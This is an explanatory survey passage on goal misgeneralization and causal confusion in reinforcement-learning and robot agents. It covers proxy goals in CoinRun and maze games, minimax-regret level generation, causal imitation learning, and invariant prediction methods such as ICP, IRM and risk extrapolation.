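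*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, looked for similar channels in an agent that collects three keys and a gem. It found that the same channels responded to all of these objects at different strengths, with no separate channel for each. Adding a constant to every number in one layer changed the agent's first choice from the blue key (93% of runs) to the green one (94%). The author warns that this kind of steering may work through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses. Setting numbers to zero in part of the map reliably kept the agent out of that part, and this is better evidence because zero is within the normal range.

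### Tests on larger agents

Robot models that take camera images and a written instruction are now so large that these tests are harder to interpret. In training, each scene often comes with only one task, so a robot can succeed without reading the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that two models still succeeded in 69.1% and 51.7% of simulated tasks without the instruction.

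Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. Across four models in simulation, the robot arm went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two models on real robots behaved similarly. A simple classifier could read the newly requested object from the models' internal activity, so the information was present but rarely controlled the arm.

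The models still responded to language. When a random sentence replaced the instruction, the score of one model, π₀.₅, fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on a set of tasks that each have a different scene. On a set where all tasks share one scene, so that only the instruction distinguishes them, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. We would expect this if training teaches a model to use the instruction mainly when the scene doesn't already identify the task. *InstructMove* (2026) tested the same model in scenes that allow several actions, so that the text has to determine which one is right. A new description could redirect the model, but when the instruction named only "object", the arm still reached for something in every one of 100 scenes. Testers should therefore include requests for which the right response is to do nothing, though a capable language model may recognize an odd request as a test.

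Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, show why one change may not be enough to identify which factor an agent uses. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six models went almost exclusively to the requested object's old position, and π₀.₅ reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes. The scene may have triggered a familiar movement, or the object's name may have triggered a movement to where that object used to be. To distinguish these explanations, they also kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object. Three models went to the position used in the scene's original task. The other three, including π₀.₅ in most episodes, went to where the newly named object had been in training.

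To see how this happens in π₀.₅, the researchers blocked two routes by which the instruction reaches the arm. They also excluded cases in which the moved object lay at another task's usual place, which reduced the 42 successes to 29. Blocking the route through the image, where the model links the name to what the camera sees, cut the successes from 29 to 0. Blocking the direct route from instruction to action raised them from 29 to 64. With the objects in their usual places, the model still succeeded in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route, so an ordinary test would not have revealed this route's effect.

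On a larger set of tasks, strengthening the route through the image and weakening the direct one, without retraining, raised the share of episodes in which π₀.₅ reached the moved object from 22.0% to 52.6%. In the older model π₀, neither cut ever made the model reach the moved object. π₀ apparently has no hidden working mechanism for finding a moved object and would need further training to acquire one.

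## Designing training environments that pull the factors apart

A developer who finds that an agent follows the wrong factor can retrain it on levels where that factor and the causal one call for different actions. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, varying the share of training levels that had the coin at a random spot. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much more likely to fetch a moved coin than when none did, and higher shares helped further.

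Agents' reliance on a spurious cue was harder to remove in the maze game. The region that could hold the cheese ranged from size 1 to size 16, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

One likely reason is that a wider region rules out one proxy goal but not a similar one. If the region is five squares wide, the cheese is usually not in the corner, so a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there often fails, but one that heads for the upper right and then takes any cheese nearby still does almost perfectly. The moved coins could lie anywhere the figure could reach, so even a few of them contradicted both kinds of proxy goal.

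### Variety of the wrong kind

Procgen's designers built its games to produce varied levels, and agents trained on them still learned the wrong goal. The average reward that an agent loses in training by following a proxy goal is

loss = α × *L*,

where α is the share of distinguishing levels and *L* is the average loss in one of them. If the coin always lies beside the wall, α is zero. Generating a thousand times as many levels leaves it at zero.

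| What varies between levels | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Layout and obstacles | Nothing about the goal, though the agent learns to play better |
| Background | The background from the reward |
| Position of the wall, with the coin still beside it | Nothing about the goal |
| Position of the coin, on the only route to the wall | Almost nothing, since an agent running to the wall touches the coin anyway |
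| Position of the coin, off that route | The coin from the wall, and from simply moving right |

Some randomly placed coins land on the agent's route, so the share of levels that really distinguished the two goals was probably below 2%.

### Why average reward permits a proxy goal

How rare can distinguishing levels be before training stops ruling out the proxy? Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work this out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale returns (total rewards) to lie between 0 and 1 and define two kinds of level:

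- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
- In a *C*-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible return for the intended goal.

The words "at least one" are needed because a proxy goal does not always determine everything an agent does. A mouse that only wants to reach the corner may then stay there or wander on to the cheese, and it loses reward only if it stays.

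Suppose a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are *C*-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Training is never perfect, so assume it finds a policy with an average return within ε of the best. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, training could find a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than β*C* of the intended return there.

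The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal in every level and, in each distinguishing level, does so in a way that loses more than *C*. It earns the maximum in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels, it earns at least 0 and the best policy earns at most 1, so it falls short by at most 1. Its average shortfall in training is therefore at most α.

If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 in return, so training that only gets within 0.02 of the best return can stop at this policy. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and *C* = 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible. Which nearly optimal policy training finds still depends on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm.

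### Training against the worst case

The proposed alternative is to minimize regret, the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return the policy gets:

*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ),

where θ is the level, *V* is the expected return and the maximum runs over all policies π′. Minimax expected regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest under the distribution of levels that is worst for that policy. We can picture an adversary, a program that keeps choosing the levels in which the current policy falls furthest short.

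The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return in deployment. If the policy can observe everything about the level, some policy is optimal in every level and so has zero regret. Any policy within ε of the best therefore has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so regret there can't exceed ε either. In the numerical example, the proxy policy has a regret above 0.5 in a distinguishing level, so training accurate to 0.02 rules it out, however rare such levels are in the original distribution.

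If the adversary is imperfect but always gets within δ of the worst case, the bound weakens only to ε + δ. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best under every possible distribution must be an approximate minimax-regret policy.

The guarantee can weaken much more when the agent can't see everything. For example, if in some levels the coin lies off-screen to the left or right, and the agent has time to try only one side, its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, whatever it does. A policy that also has a regret of 0.5 in levels with a visible coin then has the same worst-case regret as one that plays those levels perfectly, so the criterion no longer favours the better policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement that then reduces regret in the remaining levels. This refinement matters for CoinRun, where the screen shows only part of the level.

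Choosing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret is simpler but fails, because the lowest returns come from levels that nobody can solve. When the researchers tried it in a maze game, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of the adversary's store for most training distributions, whereas about 18% of ordinary mazes are unsolvable. The agents didn't learn to do well in either kind of level.

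### Tests in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary and regret-based training in three small maze games. The cheese usually lies in the top left corner in Cheese in the Corner and on a dish in Cheese on a Dish. Keys and Chests is a grid version of Langosco's game. Its usual levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and further runs used zero and 100%. Training used PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and each test used 256 distinguishing levels.

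They compared three ways of choosing levels:

- Ordinary training, known as domain randomization, draws new levels from a fixed distribution.
- Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some cycles it samples new levels and estimates the agent's regret in them, and in others it trains the agent on stored levels. The levels with the highest estimated regret stay in the store.
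- ACCEL does the same and also makes edited copies of the levels it has just used, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could multiply any distinguishing level that ACCEL had found.

One version of each method estimated regret by calculating the best possible return exactly, with a search algorithm written for the game. The other used the highest return the agent had achieved in the level, which needs no knowledge of the game.

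| Game | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Worked at shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

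Agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels and reached the proxy goal in levels that distinguished it from the intended goal, so their failures came from learning the wrong goal, not from a lack of skill. The share of distinguishing levels needed in training varies between games. CoinRun agents improved greatly with 2%, but a developer can't assume that 2% will be enough in other games.

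ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. If each of the 256 parallel games gets a new level in every sampling cycle, a rough estimate is that ACCEL samples 1.6 million levels in a run of 200 million steps, of which about 16 are distinguishing. Ordinary training encounters about as many distinguishing levels but uses each only once, while ACCEL can keep them, train on them repeatedly and make edited copies.

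Two further experiments separate the effect of choosing levels from other influences. In Cheese on a Dish, the observation encoded the dish in six channels and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier for the network to pick up. With only one channel for each, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra dish channels made ordinary training much more likely to fail, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before.

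The other experiment trained agents for longer. With 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't make agents as robust as most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Those methods need more computing time per run, about 80 minutes instead of 40 on one processor in the two cheese games.

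### Where regret-based training failed

The failure in Keys and Chests came from the regret estimate. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 3 chests, but the agent's best return so far and its latest return are both 1. The estimated regret is then 0, although the true regret is 2. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent is unlikely to find a high return by chance, and the adversary drops these levels when it should keep them.

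*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that poor regret estimates can also favour levels where the agent does badly only because of randomness. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes estimating regret from negative advantages, which improved performance over existing estimates. Its tests measured general performance, so it's unclear how much the new estimate helps against proxy goals.

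All the main methods also failed when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, because they had none to find or copy. ACCEL prevented the failure even in this case when the researchers let it move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. In one maze with 122 possible cheese positions, some agents that did well on average still regularly missed the cheese in certain positions.

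### The two assumptions

Both the theorem and the experiments assume that the developer can generate distinguishing levels. The developer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance, since high regret can reveal it, but the level generator must be able to produce combinations of factors that separate it from the intended goal. If the generator always places the coin at the wall, the adversary can't separate the two. The factor table is therefore still useful as a list of what the generator should be able to vary independently. If no distinguishing levels are available before deployment, the developer can instead let the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

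The other assumption is that the reward is correct in those levels. In CoinRun it is, because the game rewards touching the coin wherever it lies. A reward learned from human preferences may favour the wall, and more preference data of the same kind would not correct this. An agent that runs to the wall would then have low measured regret, and the adversary would generate other levels instead.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

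Many agents learn from recordings of an expert instead of from reward. In behaviour cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from each observation. This can produce causal confusion, in which the network bases its prediction on something that accompanies the action without causing it.

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia et al., 2026) repeats the standard example from de Haan et al. (2019). A driver brakes for a pedestrian, and the brake light on the dashboard comes on. In the recordings, the light is on in nearly every frame in which the driver is braking, so a network trained on them can learn to brake when the light is on. When this network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for the pedestrian. A network trained without the dashboard in view would have had to learn from the road, so extra information can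 make an imitator worse.

An agent's own previous action can mislead it in the same way. If a player holds each key for one second on average and the recording has 20 frames per second, copying the previous action is right in about 95% of frames. At 5 frames per second, it is right in only 80%. Copying fails in the rare frames where the player changes action, which are the ones that matter.

De Haan and colleagues trained one policy that can act on any chosen subset of the factors, then found the right subset by intervention. One way is to let the policy drive with different subsets and compare the rewards. A policy that uses the road but not the light would avoid the pedestrian, unlike one that uses only the light. The other way is to ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. A few such answers can identify the right subset even when hours of further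 recordings would not.

### Rewarding informative actions

An agent can also run experiments itself. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) uses the example of a farm with a rooster that crows before every sunrise. An agent that only watches this farm may predict sunrise from the crowing. If it moves somewhere without roosters, it finds that the sun rises anyway.

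Their method repeats four steps:

1. Collect data from an agent acting in the environment.
2. Fit a model that predicts each factor from the factors one moment earlier, with a penalty that keeps the number of links small.
3. Pick a link to test, and reward the agent for producing a case that would contradict it. If the model says that a high value of one factor raises another, the agent earns reward for making the first high and the second low.
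4. Train the agent on this reward, add the new data and fit the model again.

One definition of the correct causal model resembles minimax regret: it is the model with the smallest prediction error when each model is tested under the policy that makes its error largest. Random behaviour can be a poor substitute for such a policy. If an agent must make 20 correct choices between two actions to reach a state that reveals a model's error, a random agent gets there about once in a million attempts.

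In a grid world with keys, chests, food and a lamp, this approach produced better causal models than data from a random agent or from an agent trained on the game's own reward. The experiments measured the model's accuracy, not how well an agent performed with it, and a person had defined the factors by hand. The agent can test only what its actions can change. It can't move the coin in CoinRun, so somebody still has to edit the level.

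### When the expert knows more than the imitator

Nobody can intervene on a recording, but knowing how it was produced can partly make up for that. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) study a simulated robot that learns to cross a maze from an expert's runs. The expert knows which way the robot's body is facing, but the imitator has only a compass. A hidden wind disturbs both the compass and the robot's progress.

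During training, the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns. The imitator may learn to turn right when the compass points east, although an eastward gust causes both the reading and the expert's turn. If it does, it will turn into walls when the wind changes. To prevent this, designers can draw a causal graph of the task and use it to select observations that don't introduce such a misleading link. In this task, those are the robot's position, joint angles and speeds, but not the compass reading.

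Choosing the right inputs was not enough on long tasks. Behaviour cloning on the selected inputs reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one and 30.8% in a still longer task with a humanoid robot. Small errors added up until the robot was somewhere the expert had never been. Tagor and colleagues therefore combined the selection with methods that let the agent practise, including one that gives a reward of 1 for each of the expert's recorded steps and 0 for each of the agent's own. The combined methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success, while methods that used every observation stayed near zero. The tasks were built to contain this kind of confounding, and the method requires someone to supply a correct graph.

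*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a related approach in Atari games with part of the screen hidden. In one game, the player protects carrots from a gopher, and the hidden part included the gopher's tunnel. The agent played more reactively than the demonstrator and scored higher.

Sometimes the recordings contain a natural substitute for an experiment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a program may learn that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also change ticket prices, but they should affect sales only through the price. If a rise in fuel costs adds $10 to the price and sales then fall by 20 tickets, each extra dollar reduces sales by about two tickets. Economists call a variable like fuel costs an instrument. The estimate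 is unreliable if the instrument also affects the outcome in some other way.

### Can enough varied data replace intervention?

Large language models first learn from a huge, fixed collection of text. Researchers disagree about whether enough variety in such data would remove causal confusion without deliberate interventions. One argument is that variety can't do this if an important cause is missing from the data.

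Suppose people wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun is out, and a model sees their clothes but not the weather. Among people in shorts, 90% buy ice cream in the sun and 10% buy it without sun. If 75% of the people in shorts are in the sun, the best prediction for a person in shorts is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

In a cloudier place, where only 25% of people in shorts are in the sun, the correct prediction is 0.3. More data from the first place only makes the estimate of 0.7 more precise. Adding an equal number of people in shorts from the second place moves the prediction to 0.5, which is wrong in both places. Labeling each observation with its place would let a model learn a separate prediction for each, and some training objectives use such labels to look for relations that hold everywhere.

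The error gets worse if someone acts on the prediction. Suppose half of all people are in the sun, half wear shorts, and wearing shorts has no effect on whether someone buys ice cream. At the first location, 70% of people in shorts buy ice cream, compared with 30% of the others. A shop that handed out free shorts there would still sell no more ice cream.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a large model can infer the hidden cause from other clues, such as sunglasses or the date. This helps only as far as the clues are reliable. Suppose people in shorts wear sunglasses 90% of the time in the sun and 10% of the time otherwise. For someone in shorts and sunglasses, the right prediction is 0.87 in the sunny place and 0.70 in the cloudy one. The gap between the places is still 0.17, down from 0.4. Defenders of the argument add that several hidden causes may fit a model's fixed training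 data equally well, with no way to tell which is real.

A related reply is that compression may favor causal rules. Spurious patterns predict only some of the data, so a model that has to predict a lot of it might do better to replace many shallow patterns with the causal rule behind them. This is plausible where the data contain exceptions to the spurious patterns. But image networks often rely on the background even when their training pictures include counterexamples, and the coin game has no such exceptions in training, because the wall predicts where the reward is in every level.

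Text also contains explicit knowledge about causes, including reports of experiments. Most people know that smoking causes cancer without having run a trial. A model could learn this too, along with general principles such as the difference between correlation and causation. The sceptics accept that models will learn to discuss causality well, but doubt that they will reliably apply what they have read when choosing actions.

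The last reply is that models can learn from more than fixed data. A contribution to the online discussion *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* argues that a model which acts must predict the consequences of its actions, written P(*X* | do(*A*)), and that it could learn to do this by continuing to interact with users and the world. This is probably the strongest reply, since acting is a form of intervention, but acting doesn't guarantee the right interventions. The language model in the tool-use experiment learned from the results of its own actions and still picked up irrelevant cues, because those cues always accompanied one kind of question.

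### Newer evidence on scale

Yue and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence that scale can help. They trained networks of four sizes, up to 1.2 billion parameters, to play 3D video games, using between 6% and 100% of a dataset of more than 8,300 hours of human play. In a simple artificial task, more data and deeper networks together made the policy rely more on the causal signal, and the game-playing networks showed a similar trend. With little data, networks that predicted their actions directly were prone to copying the previous action. More data reduced this, as did adding a separate small network to turn the main network's output into key presses and mouse movements.

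These results don't contradict the ice cream argument, which concerns causes that never appear in the data. The cause of a player's action is usually visible on the screen, and a larger collection contains more moments at which the player changes action, which are the exceptions the network needs.

*Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) found that language models answered causal questions better after training on more of them, especially when the difficulty rose gradually. Each condition in the comparison of training orders used 64,800 questions about interventions and counterfactuals. This supports scaling up data from simulators in particular, because a simulator can compute an intervention's effect, which a passive record often can't show.

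Language model agents still have trouble finding hidden causes. In *CausalGame* (2026), agents based on leading models, including GPT-5.5, had to survive in games governed by a mechanism that they could discover only by investigating. They generally failed to identify it, and reasoning more before acting did not consistently help. In one family of games, only two runs, about 0.3% of the total, reached the best outcome. Both found a successful strategy by trial and error and scored zero on causal reasoning.

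## Using several environments or several hypotheses to find the causal factor

A developer who can't edit the levels may still have data from several environments, such as recordings from different cities. A rule that predicts an outcome from its causes should stay the same in all of them, a property known as invariance. If a rule changes between environments, it probably relies on something other than the causes, so comparing environments can help the developer find such rules.

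The driver who brakes for pedestrians makes a convenient example. Let *X*₁ be the urgency of the situation on the road, *Y* how hard the expert brakes, and *X*₂ the reading of an imprecise dashboard gauge that measures braking:

*Y* = *X*₁ + noise

*X*₂ = *Y* + gauge noise.

*X*₁ and the noise in *Y* each have variance 1, and the gauge noise has variance *v*, which differs between cars. Linear regression, which minimizes mean squared error, gives a coefficient of 1 in every car when it predicts *Y* from *X*₁. When it predicts *Y* from *X*₂, the coefficient is 2/(2 + *v*), which is 0.67 when *v* = 1 and 0.25 when *v* = 6.

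Ordinary training pools the data. With equal amounts from these two cars and both variables as inputs, regression gives 0.78*X*₁ + 0.22*X*₂. This pooled rule has a mean squared error of about 0.605 + 0.049*v*, which is 0.65 in one car and 0.90 in the other. The causal rule, which uses only *X*₁, has an error of 1 in both. The pooled rule has the lower error when *v* is below 8, but in a car with *v* = 100 its error is 5.5.

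### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned invariance into a statistical procedure:

1. Take every subset *S* of the candidate variables, including the empty set.
2. Predict *Y* from *S* by regression, and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments.
3. Reject the subsets that fail the test at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
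4. Keep only the variables that appear in every remaining subset: *Ŝ* = ⋂ {*S* : *S* not rejected}.

If *S*\* is the true set of direct causes, then

P(*Ŝ* ⊆ *S*\*) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is that the true set passes its own test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the intersection contains nothing outside it.

The table shows the procedure applied to cars A (*v* = 1) and B (*v* = 6), and to a third car C, which has the same gauge as A but drives in a city where urgency varies more (*X*₁ has variance 4).

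| Variables used | Car A | Car B | Car C | Same in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error 2 | Error 2 | Error 5 | No |
| *X*₁ | Coefficient 1, error 1 | Coefficient 1, error 1 | Coefficient 1, error 1 | Yes |
| *X*₂ | 0.67, error 0.67 | 0.25, error 1.5 | 0.83, error 0.83 | No |
| *X*₁ and *X*₂ | 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | 0.86 and 0.14, error 0.86 | 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | No |

With all three cars, only *X*₁ remains. With only A and B, the empty set also passes, so the procedure returns nothing. Changing the gauge can rule it out as a cause of braking, but confirming that *X*₁ is a cause requires a change in *X*₁.

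In the coin game's training levels, the procedure would also return no variables. The coin's position passes the test on its own, and so does the wall's, so the two subsets have no variable in common. Returning no variables is correct here because the data don't distinguish the coin's position from the wall's.

The procedure finds all the direct causes of *Y* if, for example, each other variable has an environment in which it alone is changed. The way *Y* itself arises must stay the same in every environment. The grouping into environments also must not depend on *Y* or its effects, so a developer can't use successful and failed runs as two environments. The number of subsets to test doubles with each added variable and exceeds a million for 20 variables. The procedure also needs someone to supply the variables, so it can't work on raw pixels. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen*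 (2016) adds that a causal finding is hard to check on the data at hand. An agent's developer can often check it by intervention, as in the tests with moved coins.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapted the idea to neural networks that learn their own features. Their method (IRM) looks for a representation Φ on which one final classifier *w* is the best choice in every environment at once:

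minimize Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* also minimizes *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) in each environment *e*.

*R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, also called its risk. Solving this exactly is too hard, so the practical version fixes *w* at 1 and adds a penalty:

Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ (∂*R*ₑ(*w*Φ)/∂*w* at *w* = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero if scaling the output up or down would not reduce the loss. For the pooled braking rule, it is −0.25 in car A and +0.25 in car B, so the output is too weak for car A and too strong for car B.

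For a rule *aX*₁ + *bX*₂, the derivative is zero when

*a* + 2*b* = *a*² + 2*ab* + (2 + *v*)*b*².

Subtracting this equation for *v* = 1 from the one for *v* = 6 leaves 5*b*² = 0, so the gauge gets no weight. Then *a* must be 1 or 0, and the loss term rules out 0. IRM finds the causal rule from cars A and B, where invariant causal prediction returned nothing, because it picks the most accurate stable rule without controlling the probability of naming a false cause. A finite λ leaves some weight on the gauge, about 0.03 for λ = 1,000.

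These methods depend on keeping the data from each environment separate. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that developers routinely shuffle their data, which destroys the information about which correlations vary between environments.

### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare only the losses. The simpler of their two methods, V-REx, penalizes differences between environments:

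Σₑ *R*ₑ + β Var(*R*₁, …, *R*ₘ).

The other, MM-REx, minimizes the largest weighted sum of the losses, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative down to a limit λ_min:

(1 − *m*λ_min) maxₑ *R*ₑ + λ_min Σₑ *R*ₑ.

With two cars and λ_min = −1, the weights are 2 for the worse car and −1 for the better one. The pooled braking rule then scores 2 × 0.90 − 0.65 = 1.15, and the causal rule scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the method selects the causal rule for its lower score. The 1.15 is the error the pooled rule would have in a car with *v* = 2 × 6 − 1 = 11. The method is named for extending the difference between the two known cars to an unobserved one.

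Equal losses are a poor guide to the causal rule when some environments are harder to predict than others. Suppose drivers in one city brake more erratically, so that the noise in *Y* has variance 2 there. The causal rule now has losses of 1 and 2, and a strong penalty on the gap can make predictions worse for the easier city. IRM handles this case because the best coefficient on *X*₁ is still 1. However, risk extrapolation can help when only the mix of inputs changes, a case IRM does not address.

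Krueger and colleagues tested both approaches on coloured digits. Colour matched the label in 80% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test examples. A model using only shape could predict at most 75% of the labels correctly.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Training on the worst environment | 88.9% | 22.3% |
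| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Plain training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The invariance methods did almost as well as a network that never saw colour. But according to the paper, some of these results relied on tuning with the test set, which a developer doesn't have before deployment.

### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that IRM can need very many environments. In their linear model, it recovers the right classifier if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. With fewer, some classifier that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower loss than the best causal classifier.

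With too few training environments, a combination of spurious features can look causal. Suppose there are two spurious features, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) times some strength, plus noise of variance 1. The strengths are 2 and 1 in one training environment, and 1 and 2 in the other. Each feature's strength changes between environments, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both, so it looks causal. In a new environment with strengths of −1 and −2, the sum has a strength of −3 and usually predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with strengths of 2 and 2 would have exposed the problem, because the sum's strength there is 4. But an image may have thousands of spurious dimensions, so many more environments may be needed.

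For nonlinear networks, one can construct a classifier that uses only the causal features on inputs close to the training environments and all features everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, and a boundary at 1.5 times the typical squared distance from each environment's centre, this classifier differs from the causal classifier on fewer than one training example in ten trillion, so the two have almost the same IRM penalty. But it can be wrong more than 97% of the time in a sufficiently different environment where the spurious correlations are reversed.

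This proves that a bad solution can look nearly perfect, but it doesn't show that training will find one. Arjovsky and colleagues had already acknowledged that they had no guarantee for the nonlinear case, and they reported that two environments were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that if the training environments cover all the possibilities, plain training should do equally well. That may not hold when the coverage is very uneven. Krueger and colleagues note that plain training will still learn to rely on colour if nearly all the data come from environments where colour predicts the label.

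### Benchmarks where plain training did as well

Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, challenged it empirically in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared nine algorithms on seven image collections, each divided into several environments. They held out one environment at a time, tried 20 random settings per algorithm and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Plain training, done carefully, matched the best results. On the PACS images, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. A larger network probably accounts for some of that lead, but the study compared all nine algorithms on equal terms.

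Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx on four of the collections:

| Collection | Plain training | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

One reply is that most of these collections don't test for spurious correlations, because their environments differ in style while the relation between image and label stays much the same. Ye and colleagues measured a large correlation shift in Colored MNIST but none in PACS, so an invariance method has little to correct in PACS.

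That reply doesn't explain the tie on Colored MNIST, which comes from how the settings are chosen. A classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of the training data on average, and one that uses only shape is right on at most 75%. A developer who keeps the version with the highest accuracy on held-out training data will therefore discard the one that ignores colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A developer could hold out a whole training environment and use it to choose the settings, but this helps only if that environment differs from the rest in the same way the test environment will.

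These comparisons date from 2020 and used image networks of that time, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on today's large models. But choosing settings without test data is difficult regardless of the network's size.

### The version for reinforcement learning

Because an agent's return also depends on causes of causes, Zhang and colleagues apply invariant causal prediction repeatedly in block MDPs, where environments share hidden states but differ in appearance:

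1. Store the agent's experience, with a label for the environment it came from.
2. Find the variables that cause the reward.
3. For each variable found, find the variables that cause its next value.
4. Continue until no new variable appears.

With *n* variables, each test uses the stricter level α/*n*. In CartPole, the two velocities should appear only in the second round.

Their main theorem concerns the full set of direct and indirect causes of the reward. Two observations that agree on these variables have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next values of these variables, in every environment. The theorem makes three assumptions:

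- Each observation comes from only one hidden state.
- Given the current observation, the next values of different variables are independent of one another.
- Each environment results from a change to a single observed variable.

A separate result shows that the procedure finds this set if the relationships are linear and the training environments meet the conditions of Peters and colleagues for every variable in the set.

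The two results are hard to combine. The main theorem requires that environments differ only in variables that do not affect the reward, since otherwise they would not share the same hidden dynamics. But the braking example shows that such changes may not be enough to identify the causes. If a single policy that ignores wallpaper collects data in environments that differ only in wallpaper, the reward has the same distribution in all of them, so the empty set passes the test. In their linear experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the noise on all three variables, including the causal ones. The procedure correctly kept two variables and dropped the third, and a predictor trained on those two still worked when the third took new values.

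For images, one method trains an encoder to predict rewards and next observations. A second network is trained to identify the environment from the encoder's output, while the encoder is trained to make that identification fail. With two training environments, this method predicted the motion of a simulated cheetah against new background colours better than pooled training or invariant risk minimisation (IRM) did. IRM was also hard to tune. The original IRM experiments on coloured digits used a penalty weight of 1,000, but in a cart-and-pole task the agent learned nothing until the weight was reduced to 0.01.

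Training an encoder to hide the environment can also remove a causal factor. If the coin is always at the end in one environment but can be anywhere in another, its position helps identify the environment, so the training pushes the encoder to discard the position. Arjovsky and colleagues give the same warning about any method that forces features to have the same distribution in every environment.

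### Robust and causal reinforcement learning

Robust reinforcement learning trains a policy for the worst case within some range of changes. These changes are often small random noise, which doesn't break a correlation such as the one between daylight and heavy traffic. In 2023, Ding and colleagues instead changed one variable at a time. Their method picks a variable in a stored state and replaces its value with one from another state that differs greatly in that variable but little in the rest. A learned causal model predicts the resulting reward and next state, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered experience.

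Rewards were scaled so that an ordinary agent scored 1 in the training environment. In eight driving and robot tasks where a correlation had changed, the ordinary agent scored between 0.08 and 0.81, and the agent trained with the new method scored between 0.61 and 1.04. Training with random noise sometimes did worse than no protection. The new method worked well when 20% to 70% of the data were altered, but it failed in both the training and test environments when more than 80% were altered.

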